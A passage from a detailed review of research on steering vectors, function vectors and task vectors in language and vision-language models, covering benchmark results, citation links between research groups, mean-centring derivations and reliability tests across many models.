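*Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024), by the same four Stanford researchers, aims to stop models that describe images from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. The researchers took 50 images with accurate captions, had a GPT model write versions of the captions with invented content, and computed a text vector from the pairs much as before. They computed a second vector, for the part of the model that processes the image, by averaging the image's features over many partly masked copies and subtracting the features of the original. They did this because they had found that averaging over disturbed copies reduces hallucination. The figures are percentages of captions that mention an absent object.

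| Model | No steering | Text vector | Image vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 | 35.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 54.0 | 48.7 | 49.1 | 43.4 |

On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, the two vectors together raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.5%. The vectors were the same for every benchmark, but their strengths varied. Captioning used 0.2 for the image vector and 0.4 for the text vector, while the other benchmarks used 0.9 for both.

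The text vector shortened LLaVA's captions by about a tenth, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to contain errors. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) later traced part of the method's effect to competition between the end-of-text token and other tokens. Shortening probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the steered captions still mentioned slightly more of the objects that were in the image. Liu, Ye and colleagues also found that the text vector shifted attention from the text towards the image.

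In-context vectors worked less well for answering questions about images. *LIVE* (Peng, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested IDEFICS-9B on VQAv2, a large set of such questions. The model scored 29.3% with no demonstrations, 34.8% with an in-context vector, and 56.2% with 32 demonstrations. On OKVQA, where the questions need outside knowledge, the vector barely improved the score. Task and function vectors also fell well short of 32 demonstrations on both sets. Peng and colleagues suggest that questions like "What is this?" and "How many are there?" require different skills, which one vector can't capture.

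They therefore trained a vector for each layer so that the model's outputs with the vectors would match its outputs with 32 random demonstrations and also fit the correct answers. The model reached 58.5% on VQAv2 with about a twenty-fifth of the computation that 32 demonstrations require. Like the in-context vector method, this one injects vectors at all layers, but it learns them through training instead of calculating them arithmetically. Because the training also uses the correct answers, the gain over demonstrations doesn't come purely from compressing them.

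*Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) splits the trained effect further, into a "context vector" and a "readout vector", in the related model Idefics2. The context vector alone raised by 10 percentage points the share of VQAv2 prompts on which the right answer was the most probable of the possible answers. Yet the model produced the right answer on only 0.3% of prompts, because without the readout vector the most probable next token usually wasn't an answer. Evidently, a model can favor the right answer over the others without answering in the right form, and a single accuracy score doesn't measure the two separately.

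By 2025 the Stanford group's own method no longer used demonstrations. In *Fractional Reasoning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave the model each problem twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to answer directly, and took the first principal direction of the differences in activations. They then generated answers with this direction applied at 20 different strengths and chose the most common answer. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 86.9% to 89.5% on GSM8K and from 31.8% to 37.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Part of the gain may come simply from more varied answers, which the researchers name as a benefit in their experiments on getting a model to check its own solution.

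### Where in-context vectors belong

Researchers who study in-context learning usually group in-context vectors with their own discoveries. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes function vectors and in-context vectors as concurrent with task vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, also group the three, as ways of distilling a function from a few demonstrations. Peng and colleagues use "in-context vector" as the general term for all of them.

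Brumley and colleagues class both in-context vectors and representation engineering as "top-down", because in-context vectors are made by comparing overall activity without identifying the components responsible. They call function vectors "bottom-up", since those start from individual attention heads. Their appendix groups in-context vectors with contrastive activation addition.

One side classifies by the data and the date and the other by how the researcher finds the vector, and nobody seems to have fully debated the matter. Brumley and colleagues don't apply their own criterion consistently. They group task vectors with detailed component analysis, although Hendel and colleagues took theirs from the whole residual stream without singling out any components. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, another survey from 2025, includes task vectors in its taxonomy of representation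 engineering, so that label doesn't clearly separate the methods.

The stronger argument is for grouping in-context vectors with activation steering. The model does no in-context learning while it produces them, and the operations are almost the same as those of representation engineering. In their 2024 work on images, Liu, Ye and colleagues also cited their own in-context vector paper, together with Zou and colleagues, as work on representation engineering.

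## Who cited whom, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Todd and colleagues introduced function vectors and Hendel and colleagues introduced task vectors. Researchers had already been steering language models with vectors for over a year, but neither group cited any of that work at first. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues had published *Activation Addition* in August 2023, and later renamed it *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They kept revising it until October 2024, so they had a year in which they could have cited the papers on function vectors and task vectors.

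In the table below, authors "use" earlier work if they test it, build on it or dispute one of its findings, and "list" it if they only name it among related papers.

| Date | Paper | What it cites from the other side | Used or listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2023 | Zou and colleagues, representation engineering | Nothing, since neither October paper was out yet | Neither |
| 23 October 2023 | Todd and colleagues, first version | No steering papers | Neither |
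| October 2023 | Hendel and colleagues | No steering papers | Neither |
| February 2024 | Todd and colleagues, revised | Seven steering papers | Listed |
| October 2024 | Turner and colleagues, revised | In-context vectors, but not function vectors or task vectors | Listed |
| 2024 | Brumley and colleagues | Function vectors and in-context vectors | Used, in a direct comparison |
| 2025 | *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey | Task vectors | Listed, as part of its taxonomy |
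| 2025 | Da Silva and colleagues, *Steering off Course* | Function vectors | Used, in tests on 36 models |
| 2026 | Nadaf, *Steerable but Not Decodable* | The decoding test for function vectors | Used, on differences in means |

### Silence in October 2023

The first version of the function vector paper cites no steering papers. It also doesn't mention task vectors, and Hendel and colleagues don't mention function vectors. The two groups published in the same month, which easily explains why they missed each other's work.

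Timing doesn't explain why both left out steering. Of the seven steering papers that Todd and colleagues later listed, five were already public. The paper by Subramani and colleagues dates from 2022, and the other four came out in 2023: Hernandez, Li and Andreas in April, the truthfulness intervention of Li, Patel and colleagues in June, activation addition in August, and representation engineering in early October. Representation engineering was only a few weeks old, too recent to expect a citation, but the rest had been out for at least two months.

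The omission is less informative for Hendel and colleagues, because they cite only 21 works. Their related-work section covers how in-context learning emerges during training, transformers trained from scratch to learn from examples, and in-context learning in large models. The closest thing to a control method they discuss is the soft prompt, a set of vectors that researchers train by gradient descent and place in front of the input. They point out that a soft prompt and a task vector both adapt the model to a task, but that the model computes the task vector in an ordinary run, without fine-tuning.

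Turner and colleagues also cite work on soft prompts, and they claim almost the same advantage for activation addition. Todd and colleagues' claim that function vectors already exist in the model is similar to both. But in October 2023 none of the three groups compared its vectors with the others'.

This leaves a gap in the argument for function vectors. A steering vector made from two prompts also comes from the model's own activations, so "already exists in the model" doesn't distinguish a function vector from it. Function vectors differ in that their heads are chosen by causal effect and there is evidence that the vector triggers a computation. A reader of the first version wouldn't learn that a rival method existed.

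Searching these reference lists by surname and year can be misleading, and an automatic count could easily report three citation links that don't exist. The "Liu et al., 2023" that Hendel et al. cite is a survey of prompting by Pengfei Liu et al., not the in-context vector paper by Sheng Liu et al., which came out a month later. The first version of the function vector paper has entries under Hernandez and Li, but they are not the steering papers by those authors.

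### Seven names in one sentence

By February 2024, Todd and colleagues had added citations to both missing groups. They call task vectors "a cousin to function vectors" that Hendel and colleagues observed independently, and say that task vectors resemble the averaged hidden state they had tried before turning to attention heads.

Todd and colleagues give the seven steering papers much less attention. They say only that the papers present related methods that modify activations at inference time to steer a model's behaviour. They don't distinguish between the methods, which differ widely.

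One shouldn't read too much into this brevity, since the revised paper has about 80 references and also covers eight papers on linguistic patterns in attention weights in a single sentence. But Todd and colleagues do engage closely with work they think matters to their argument, as when they compare function vectors with Merullo and colleagues' word arithmetic. They could have made a similar comparison with activation addition, since both groups had run experiments on GPT-J.

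Two of the seven papers, on in-context vectors and contrastive activation addition, had appeared only in November and December 2023, so Todd and colleagues were evidently following steering research by then. That doesn't mean that research influenced their method, which they had already published in October.

### The view from the steering side

The October 2024 text of Turner and colleagues' paper still doesn't cite function vectors or task vectors. It does cite representation engineering and in-context vectors, both of which came out after activation addition. An earlier text cites neither of these, so Turner and colleagues must have updated their references to include work from at least as late as November 2023. Since they added a paper that came out a month after function vectors, timing can't explain why they left function vectors out.

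They write that the work on in-context vectors "followed ours", but elsewhere they call it contemporaneous. The two papers appeared about three months apart, so either description is defensible. Hendel and colleagues call Merullo and colleagues' work concurrent, although it came out about five months before their own. Such labels are mostly used to assign credit for being first, and they are poor evidence that anyone took an idea from anyone else.

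In-context vectors seem better classified as a kind of steering, and if so, Turner and colleagues' citation of them stays within the steering literature. They cite them very briefly but spend a paragraph on Li, Patel and colleagues' truthfulness intervention, pointing out that it needs labelled data and dozens to hundreds of samples, whereas activation addition can work with two samples.

Function vectors would have fit the subject of the activation engineering paper, since the antonym vector meets its definition of activation engineering. The paper's table sorts the steering literature by where the vector comes from and whether it changes weights or activations. The sources are fine-tuning, gradient search for each query, differences in attention heads that track truth, and differences between pairs of prompts. Function vectors are averaged over prompts with demonstrations, so they would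 need a separate row, next to the one for attention heads.

Turner and colleagues say that switching off attention heads can also be seen as activation engineering, but that researchers mostly do it to interpret a model rather than to steer it. They may have thought of function vectors in the same way, as a result about how models work, which would explain why that row is missing. This is a guess, but it fits their choice of references better than the idea that they stopped following the literature in 2023.

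The omission left out evidence relevant to a question they had already raised. In the earlier text, they hoped future work would explain why adding intermediate results from different forward passes works so well. Their "Anger" experiment was about the layers *before* the recording point, while Todd and colleagues had evidence about the layers *after* the injection point. The two results concern different kinds of vector, and it would have been natural to ask whether each result also holds for the other kind.

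### The same references for different purposes

The three groups share sources even where they don't cite each other. All three cite Ilharco and colleagues on weight-space task vectors, Merullo and colleagues on word arithmetic, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2022). Two also cite Elhage and colleagues' mathematical framework for transformers. The groups mostly cite these works for different reasons.

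| Cited work | Hendel and colleagues | Todd and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilharco and colleagues | Source of the term "task vector" | Example of a task representation that researchers add to a model | A steering method that works on weights |
| Merullo and colleagues | A similar phenomenon, complementary to their own | A simpler explanation that function vectors must be tested against | Earlier evidence that models use directions in activation space |
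| Olsson and colleagues | A likely main mechanism of in-context learning | Attention patterns to compare with the selected heads | An example of switching off attention heads |
| Elhage and colleagues | No citation | The view that each head adds its own term to the residual stream | The view that attention adds a vector to the residual stream |

The row for Olsson and colleagues shows the difference best. Their paper is one of the main ones on how in-context learning works, yet Turner and colleagues cite it only for a technique. The last row is the exception, because Todd and colleagues and Turner and colleagues take the same idea from the same paper. The two literatures shared a view of the transformer before they shared any findings about vectors.

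### Shared mentors, co-authors and funders

Function vector and steering researchers were more closely connected than their first reference lists suggest. Todd and colleagues give special thanks to Evan Hernandez for advice and mentorship that they say made their research possible. Hernandez is the first author of the 2023 paper on inserting facts into a model's activations. Turner and colleagues name that paper and Subramani and colleagues' paper as the pioneering work in activation engineering, but the first version of Todd and colleagues' paper didn't cite Hernandez's.

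David Bau, the senior author of the function vector paper, had also written an earlier paper with Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas, Hanspeter Pfister and Martin Wattenberg, among others, on the internal representations of a model trained on a synthetic task. Those four wrote the truthfulness intervention paper with Oam Patel. Bau's group therefore probably knew of steering by October 2023, and either didn't think it relevant enough to a paper about in-context learning or hadn't got round to adding it.

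Turner and colleagues cite two of Bau's earlier papers, but not his group's research on functions. They cite the joint paper with Li as evidence that directions in activation space have causal effects. The other paper is on locating and editing facts in GPT models, and they compare one of their own vectors to its method. They made that vector by subtracting the activations on "The Eiffel Tower is in France" from those on "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". With the vector added, GPT-2-XL continued a sentence about where people go to see the tower with "the Vatican".

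The function vector and representation engineering groups also have institutional links. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded much AI safety research, supported four of the function vector paper's six authors, and the US National Science Foundation also funded the work. The Center for AI Safety, where much of the representation engineering group was based, provided computing time. Such a grant doesn't require the two groups to discuss their research, and the paper's first version acknowledges this support but doesn't cite representation engineering. The grant suggests that a safety organisation considered research on in-context learning worth supporting. Todd and colleagues say they want models to be more transparent and easier to audit, understand and control, an aim that would suit either literature.

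### From listing to testing

The later papers in the first table meet a higher standard, because running a comparison like Brumley and colleagues' or tests like Da Silva and colleagues' requires knowing a method in some detail. In both papers the function vector has become one steering method among others, as Da Silva and colleagues' title presents it.

Surveys are weaker evidence of influence because they are meant to collect related methods. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* includes task vectors, which shows that someone considered them related to the other methods it covers, but not that people who build steering vectors use anything Hendel and colleagues found.

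Researchers on in-context learning have taken up in-context vectors more readily than activation addition. Peng and colleagues and *Implicit In-context Learning* both included in-context vectors in their comparisons. The method's name and its use of demonstrations probably helped. A reader who follows those citations may not reach the research on refusal, honesty or sycophancy that steering researchers care about most.

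These examples show that some authors now draw on both bodies of research, but not how many. A search for links between the two kinds of vector is also most likely to find papers that compare them. Measuring how common such links are would require counting citations across all papers on either subject and checking what each citation is for.

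## Borrowed methods and head-to-head tests, December 2023 to 2025

Turner and colleagues still didn't cite function vectors in October 2024, but other steering researchers had been working with them for almost a year. Two months after Todd and colleagues' paper came out, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, treated function vectors as another kind of steering vector and ran experiments to try to improve them. They list generating loving text, naming capitals and answering truthfully as uses of activation steering and cite a source for each, including Todd and colleagues.

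### Removing what all activations share

Jorgensen and colleagues, at Imperial College London and King's College London, wanted to make a model's output resemble a given collection of texts. Existing methods didn't suit this well because activation addition needs an opposite to subtract, which is hard to identify for something like a fantasy story, and representation engineering needs a short description of the concept. A simple alternative is to average the model's activations over the collection and add that average, but this often works badly.

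Their explanation is that activations don't spread evenly around zero. Even on unrelated texts, they point partly in the same direction, so an average over any collection includes a large component that has nothing to do with that collection. Jorgensen and colleagues write the $i$th activation from the collection as

$$x_i = \alpha_i f + b + v_i$$

where $f$ is the direction for the property that the texts share, $b$ is the component common to all activations, and $v_i$ is everything else. Here $\alpha_i$ is not the steering strength but the amount of the property in that activation. Averaging over $n$ activations gives

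$$\mu_{\text{target}} = \bar\alpha f + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i$$

If the $v_i$ are independent and scatter around zero, the last term shrinks as $n$ grows. An average over ordinary text, of the kind the model saw in training, should be close to $b$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{training}} \approx \bar\alpha f$$

which points along $f$. The factor $\bar\alpha$ only affects the length, and the researcher sets the strength separately anyway. Jorgensen and colleagues call this subtraction mean-centring and credit earlier work on word vectors for the idea.

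Suppose a model's activations have two entries and $b=(10,0)$. Prompts that demonstrate translation average (10, 2), and prompts that demonstrate capitals average (10, −2). The cosine similarity of these averages is 0.92, so adding either one has nearly the same effect. Centring them by subtracting $b$ gives (0, 2) and (0, −2), which are exact opposites.

Jorgensen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2-XL when they averaged its activations at layer 29 over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and applied the logit lens. All three averages gave the same five top words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "mystical", those for science fiction "humankind" and "interstellar", and those for sports "victorious" and "cheering".

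The derivation doesn't guarantee that $f$ is the intended property. Averaging and subtracting also preserve anything else that the target texts share and ordinary text lacks. GPT-3.5 wrote all the stories, under an instruction to keep them to ten lines, so the genre vectors presumably also contain some of GPT-3.5's style.

### From toxic comments to capitals

For the toxicity test, Jorgensen and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 the first halves of 95 toxic comments and used classifiers to rate the continuations. To compare the methods fairly, they searched for the settings that minimised toxicity. A centred average over "loving" paragraphs gave less toxic and more positive text than the same average without centring. It also did better than the "Love" minus "Hate" vector from activation addition. When they used ordinary non-toxic comments instead of loving ones, toxicity fell without the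 text becoming much more positive, so the choice of texts gives some control over side effects.

They also steered stories from one genre towards another and counted words typical of each genre. The counts moved in the intended direction in every case they show, though counting words is as lenient a test here as it was for the wedding vector. Given an opening about a boy kicking a football, Llama 2 7B normally had him announce that he would become a professional player, but with the fantasy vector it had him find a magical fairy in the garden.

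For functional tasks, Jorgensen and colleagues took the averaged hidden state that Todd and colleagues had used as a baseline and centred it by subtracting the average over ordinary text. They tested this on GPT-J with the same six tasks and the same scoring on zero-shot prompts. At layer 15, average accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from capitals and translation into French, and the other four tasks improved only a little.

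Centring didn't help at every layer. Jorgensen and colleagues expected it to help most where activations share a strong common direction, but their measurements of that direction across layers didn't predict where centring would help. This counts against their explanation, although it could still be partly true.

They compared the centred average only with the uncentred one, not with the function vector. The function vector reached 57.5% at layer 9 in Todd and colleagues' test, so it probably still works better than the centred average. But Todd and colleagues' plain average scored only 9.5% at layer 9, against 29.2% at layer 15 in the later paper. Layer 9 evidently suits the selected heads much better than it suits the average, so a comparison at that layer exaggerates the benefit of selecting heads.

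### When two recipes are the same calculation

A centred task average is a difference in means. If $h(p)$ is the activation on prompt $p$, $P$ is the target set and $R$ is the comparison set, then

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} h(r)$$

Several methods from both literatures fit this formula, apart from differences in which token positions they use:

| Method | Target set | Comparison set |
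|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One prompt, such as "Love" | One prompt, such as "Hate" |
| Contrastive activation addition | Questions with the matching answer letter | The same questions with the opposite letter |
| Mean-centring for genres | Fantasy stories | Ordinary text |
| Mean-centring for tasks | Prompts that demonstrate antonyms | Ordinary text |
| Todd and colleagues' averaged state | Prompts that demonstrate antonyms | None |

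Contrastive activation addition subtracts within each pair and then averages, which gives the same vector as subtracting one average from the other. The common component $b$ is in both averages, so it cancels. Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that activation addition and representation engineering may work partly because they implicitly centre the activations in this way.

The simple methods of the two literatures therefore coincide once the comparison set $R$ is chosen, and Nadaf's 2026 function vectors are plain differences in means. The choice of $R$ matters a great deal. If $R$ is ordinary text, an antonym vector keeps both the question-and-answer format and the relation between the words, because ordinary text usually has neither. If $R$ consists of shuffled-label prompts, the format is in both averages and cancels, which should leave mostly the relation. Either vector might work better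 on a zero-shot prompt, since the format could help the model answer or only duplicate what the prompt already provides.

Todd and colleagues' head-based vector doesn't fit the formula. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the averaged state at layer $L$ is also a sum:

$$\bar h^{\,t}_L = \bar h^{\,t}_0 + \sum_{\ell\le L}\Big(\bar m^{\,t}_\ell + \sum_j \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}\Big)$$

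A difference in means keeps all these terms and subtracts from each its average on the comparison prompts. A function vector omits every MLP output and nearly all the heads, but it includes the selected heads' outputs with nothing subtracted. It may also include heads from layers above $L$, which cannot have contributed to the state at $L$. Todd and colleagues do use a comparison set, the shuffled-label prompts, but only to choose the heads.

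The selected heads' averages may have the same defect as the plain average, since a head can also have a constant output unrelated to the task. Jorgensen and colleagues' measurements suggest this may do less harm, because the outputs of the attention layers in the GPT-2 models also shared a common direction, but less strongly than the residual stream did. The two ideas could also be combined by centring each selected head's output before adding it to the sum.

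### Cleaning a task vector

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study what a task vector consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to interpret each one from the text in which it is active. Raising or lowering a single feature can also steer a model.

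Their task vectors were averages of the residual stream at the arrows in prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small", and they took their tasks from Todd and colleagues. When they put these vectors through an autoencoder for Gemma 1 2B, more than ten features were active on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the reconstructed vector worked less well than the original. This is partly because an autoencoder learns to reconstruct individual activations, and an average over many prompts doesn't look like any of them.

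Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ by a procedure they call task vector cleaning:

1. Start with the weights that the autoencoder gives for the task vector.
2. Rebuild a vector from these weights, add it to zero-shot prompts, and measure the loss, which is high if the model gives the right answers a low probability.
3. Change the weights to reduce the loss plus a penalty on their total size, and repeat.

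The quantity they minimise is

$$\mathcal L(\theta) = \mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_k |\theta_k|$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{NLL}}$ is the loss on the right answers. The penalty pushes the weights of unnecessary features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. Across several Gemma models and autoencoders, cleaning removed 50 to 80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss.

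Many of the remaining features were easy to interpret. For example, in "hot and cold", an antonym feature is active on "and", before the second word appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call such features task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their total activation was at the arrows, where the model is about to answer. Adding a single feature usually improved predictions on one task and had little effect on unrelated ones. Tasks that translate from English were an exception because they shared a general translation feature and needed another feature for the target language.

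Cleaning is a form of training, so when a cleaned vector works as well as the original, some of its effect may come from the optimisation. The same concern applies to Subramani and colleagues' vectors. The individual features are better evidence, because anyone can check where they are active in ordinary text. An antonym feature that responds to "hot and" in a normal sentence suggests that the model also uses this direction outside prompts with demonstrations.

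By this point researchers were using the terms "task vector" and "function vector" loosely. Kharlapenko and colleagues treat them as synonyms and describe adding such a vector to a model's activations as steering. Their own vector is neither a single recorded state, like Hendel and colleagues', nor a sum of selected heads' outputs.

### Function vectors against in-context vectors

Similar arithmetic doesn't show which vector works better for a given purpose. Function vectors and in-context vectors had both done well in their original tests, but on tasks too different for the results to be compared. Brumley and colleagues tested them together in a 2024 workshop paper, mainly on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They report seven tasks but list six. Four are functional (giving antonyms, giving synonyms, capitalising words and naming capital cities), and two are behavioural (making toxic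 sentences harmless and making negative reviews positive).

On functional tasks, they used zero-shot prompts, shuffled-label prompts with three demonstrations, and ordinary sentences. They counted an answer as correct if its first word matched that of the right answer. On behavioural tasks, they used only zero-shot prompts, and they used classifiers to check whether the text was safe or positive.

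Function vectors did better on all four functional tasks in every setting, and in-context vectors did better on both behavioural tasks. The paper gives exact figures for three of the six tasks, as percentages of successful outputs on zero-shot prompts:

| Task | No steering | Function vector | In-context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising words | 28.8 | 97.1 | 66.5 |
| Detoxification | 67.2 | 40.5 ± 33.1 | 96.2 ± 0.7 |
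| Positive sentiment | 23.8 | 15.4 ± 1.6 | 86.5 ± 4.1 |

The detoxification row comes from a base model, which the table labels Llama 2 7B in its heading but Pythia in its caption. The function vector's result varied so much between random seeds that the average of 40.5% is weak evidence of harm. On sentiment, the drop from 23.8% to 15.4% was smaller but much more consistent.

In ordinary sentences, both methods lost accuracy on functional tasks. Function vectors still did considerably better than no steering on every task, but in-context vectors had almost no effect on some. Brumley and colleagues think in-context vectors overfit to the format of the demonstrations. This is consistent with their finding that changing the format had a large effect on capitalisation.

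Function vectors also preserved fluency better. On sentiment, the function vector lowered generation entropy only from 3.52 to 3.45, while the in-context vector made the text much more repetitive. For the behavioural scores in the table, Brumley and colleagues excluded outputs with an entropy below 2.0 and considered an in-context vector only if at least 60% of its outputs met that threshold. An in-context vector could therefore score well even if up to 40% of its outputs were too repetitive to grade.

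### Do a few heads carry politeness?

Brumley and colleagues also investigated why function vectors fail on behavioural tasks. For each task, they added up the causal indirect effects of the 20 most influential heads. Function vectors worked well where this total was large, as for capitals, and badly where it was small, as for detoxification. They concluded that a small set of heads can carry a precise function, but probably not a broad behaviour.

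The correlation is plausible but rests on only six tasks, and the measurement may not suit behavioural tasks. It records each head's effect on prompts with shuffled labels. Shuffling the outputs of antonym demonstrations destroys the relation, but shuffling those of detoxification demonstrations only pairs each toxic sentence with some other polite sentence, so the prompt still shows that the answer should be polite. A head that carries politeness would then have little measured effect.

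Behavioural tasks also have no single right answer. A toxic sentence has many acceptable rewrites, and the probability of the one in the dataset may hardly change even if the model becomes much more polite. The model could therefore have politeness heads that this procedure can't find, despite the low totals. A better control might use demonstrations that repeat the toxic sentence unchanged or rewrite it without removing the insults.

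Adding the function vector at different layers gave more direct evidence that it contains some information about behaviour. The original setting adds it at layer 11 of 32. Adding it at the middle layer improved the average score on the behavioural tasks by 10.36%, and adding it at two middle layers improved it by up to 21.36%. Every change lowered accuracy on functional tasks. Brumley and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms for broad behaviours may lie in later middle layers.

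These gains are too small to close the gap with the in-context vector. If they are percentage points and start from the scores in the table, the function vector's average on the two behavioural tasks rises from about 28% to 49%, which is barely above the 46% without steering and well below the in-context vector's 91%. Fluency began to collapse when Brumley and colleagues added the function vector at more than two layers, whereas in-context vectors became less effective on all tasks when added at fewer layers.

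### A tuned method against an untuned one

For in-context vectors, Brumley and colleagues tried different strengths, numbers of demonstrations and prompt formats, and reported the best vector for each task. For function vectors, they kept the original 20 heads and did not vary the strength, explaining that Todd and colleagues never claimed it could vary and that when they tried varying it themselves, the model produced incoherent text. Early trials with different numbers of shuffled-label prompts took a lot of computation and made no significant difference.

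However, function vectors can also be scaled, and later tests on other models found that a different strength often helped. The unequal tuning affects the two main results differently. Function vectors beat a tuned competitor on functional tasks, so tuning both methods equally would probably leave that result unchanged or strengthen it. On behavioural tasks the tuned competitor won, but changing only the layer had already helped function vectors considerably. The gap is large enough that the competitor is probably better on those tasks, though the measured gap is likely too large.

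Even with equal tuning, the comparison couldn't show that selecting heads makes function vectors precise, because the two methods also differ in their source prompts, in the layers and token positions where they act, and in how they combine activations. Testing a centred average or a contrastive activation addition vector at the same layer as the function vector would have made it easier to tell which of these differences matters.

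### Reliability on behaviours

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced vectors that moved the model in the intended direction on average, but the effect varied widely between examples and was often the opposite of what was intended. No type was clearly best, and vectors from different types often pointed in different directions.

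They found that steering works better when the activation differences in the training data point in similar directions. To see what this measures, split each difference into a shared part $\mu$ and an individual part $\varepsilon_i$, as for principal components, and assume that the individual parts are independent and average to zero. If $\sigma^2$ is the average squared length of an individual part, the typical cosine similarity between two differences is roughly

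$$\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\sigma^2}$$

A similarity of 0.2 would mean that the individual part is typically twice as long as the shared part. Averaging over more pairs would estimate $\mu$ more accurately, but it wouldn't bring $\mu$ closer to the vector needed to steer a new prompt. Mean-centring has the same limit because its derivation removes $v_i$ from the average but not from the prompt being steered.

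Two of Braun's co-authors, David Krueger and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, had also worked with Brumley on the comparison. A later paper, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), cites Todd and colleagues, Hendel and colleagues, and contrastive activation addition as examples of steering that works in simple settings, and Brumley and colleagues among the more thorough evaluations that found limits. By then, steering researchers had accepted the function vector as one of their own methods, although Braun and colleagues' measure of agreement comes from steering vectors for behaviours.

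### Thirty-six models

Da Silva and colleagues (ACL 2025) ran a much larger test of reliability on functional tasks. They considered Brumley and colleagues' work the closest to their own but noted that it covered only two mid-sized models. Da Silva's team tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 11 tasks: antonyms, past tense, capitals, and translation in both directions between English and four other languages.

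They tried every layer for both function vectors and task vectors. For function vectors, they also tried eight different head counts and eight strengths. The table shows the percentage of model-task combinations in which the best setting reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five demonstrations.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, near-original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
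| Function vector, full search | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Task vectors reached 90% in only about a third of cases here, although they had preserved most of the in-context accuracy in Hendel and colleagues' models. Function vectors did worse than task vectors at every threshold with near-original settings, but better with the full search. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on how much each is tuned, as in Brumley and colleagues' comparison.

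Even these figures are generous, because Da Silva and colleagues report the best score on the same 50 test words that they used to search for settings. The full search covers 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers and 1,024 heads. With so few words, some of the improvement from 20% to 52% is probably luck. Da Silva and colleagues call their own count optimistic, and choosing the settings on separate words would very likely lower it.

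The failures didn't follow a simple pattern. Task vectors worked fairly well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions tended to help function vectors, particularly those built from many attention heads, but made task vectors less effective. Task vectors often did well at the best layer but poorly on average across layers, so a researcher who picked a layer in advance could easily miss the effect. Function vectors did poorly at translation out of English in many models.

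The attention heads may explain some of this. In GPT-J, Da Silva and colleagues found that the same few heads had large indirect effects on many tasks, as Todd and colleagues had reported. A vector from only two heads came close to the best result for capitals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the influential heads differed more from task to task. If a model uses different heads for different tasks, heads chosen for their average effect will not suit any one task very well.

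Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method for making answers more factual. It uses the logit lens to compare the model's final word probabilities with those at an earlier layer, and favours words whose probability has risen, without adding a vector. The DoLa paper had reported an improvement from 0.41 to 0.64 on one TruthfulQA score for Llama 7B. Da Silva and colleagues found that the original scoring favoured longer answers, and correcting this lowered the 0.64 to 0.52. Most of the other nine models gained little or nothing from DoLa.

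Da Silva and colleagues conclude that the assumptions behind all three methods are flawed. They have some direct evidence for this with DoLa, since right and wrong answers often become more probable at the same layer, which leaves little to compare. For function vectors, their results show that a small set of heads isn't always enough and that settings from one model don't carry over to another. These results don't show that the models lack an internal representation of the task. The models can perform many of the same tasks when given five demonstrations, so the relevant information must reach the position where they answer, perhaps through more heads or in more than one step.

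## How task vectors form and when one vector is too little, 2024 to 2026

Function vectors fail in some models that can learn the task from demonstrations. Explaining why requires knowing how a model builds its representation of the task. Researchers on in-context learning studied this in several ways, beginning with the attention heads involved.

### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads, were candidates for the mechanism behind in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had proposed in 2022 that induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, drive it. Function-vector heads are the ones that Todd and colleagues' method selects. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

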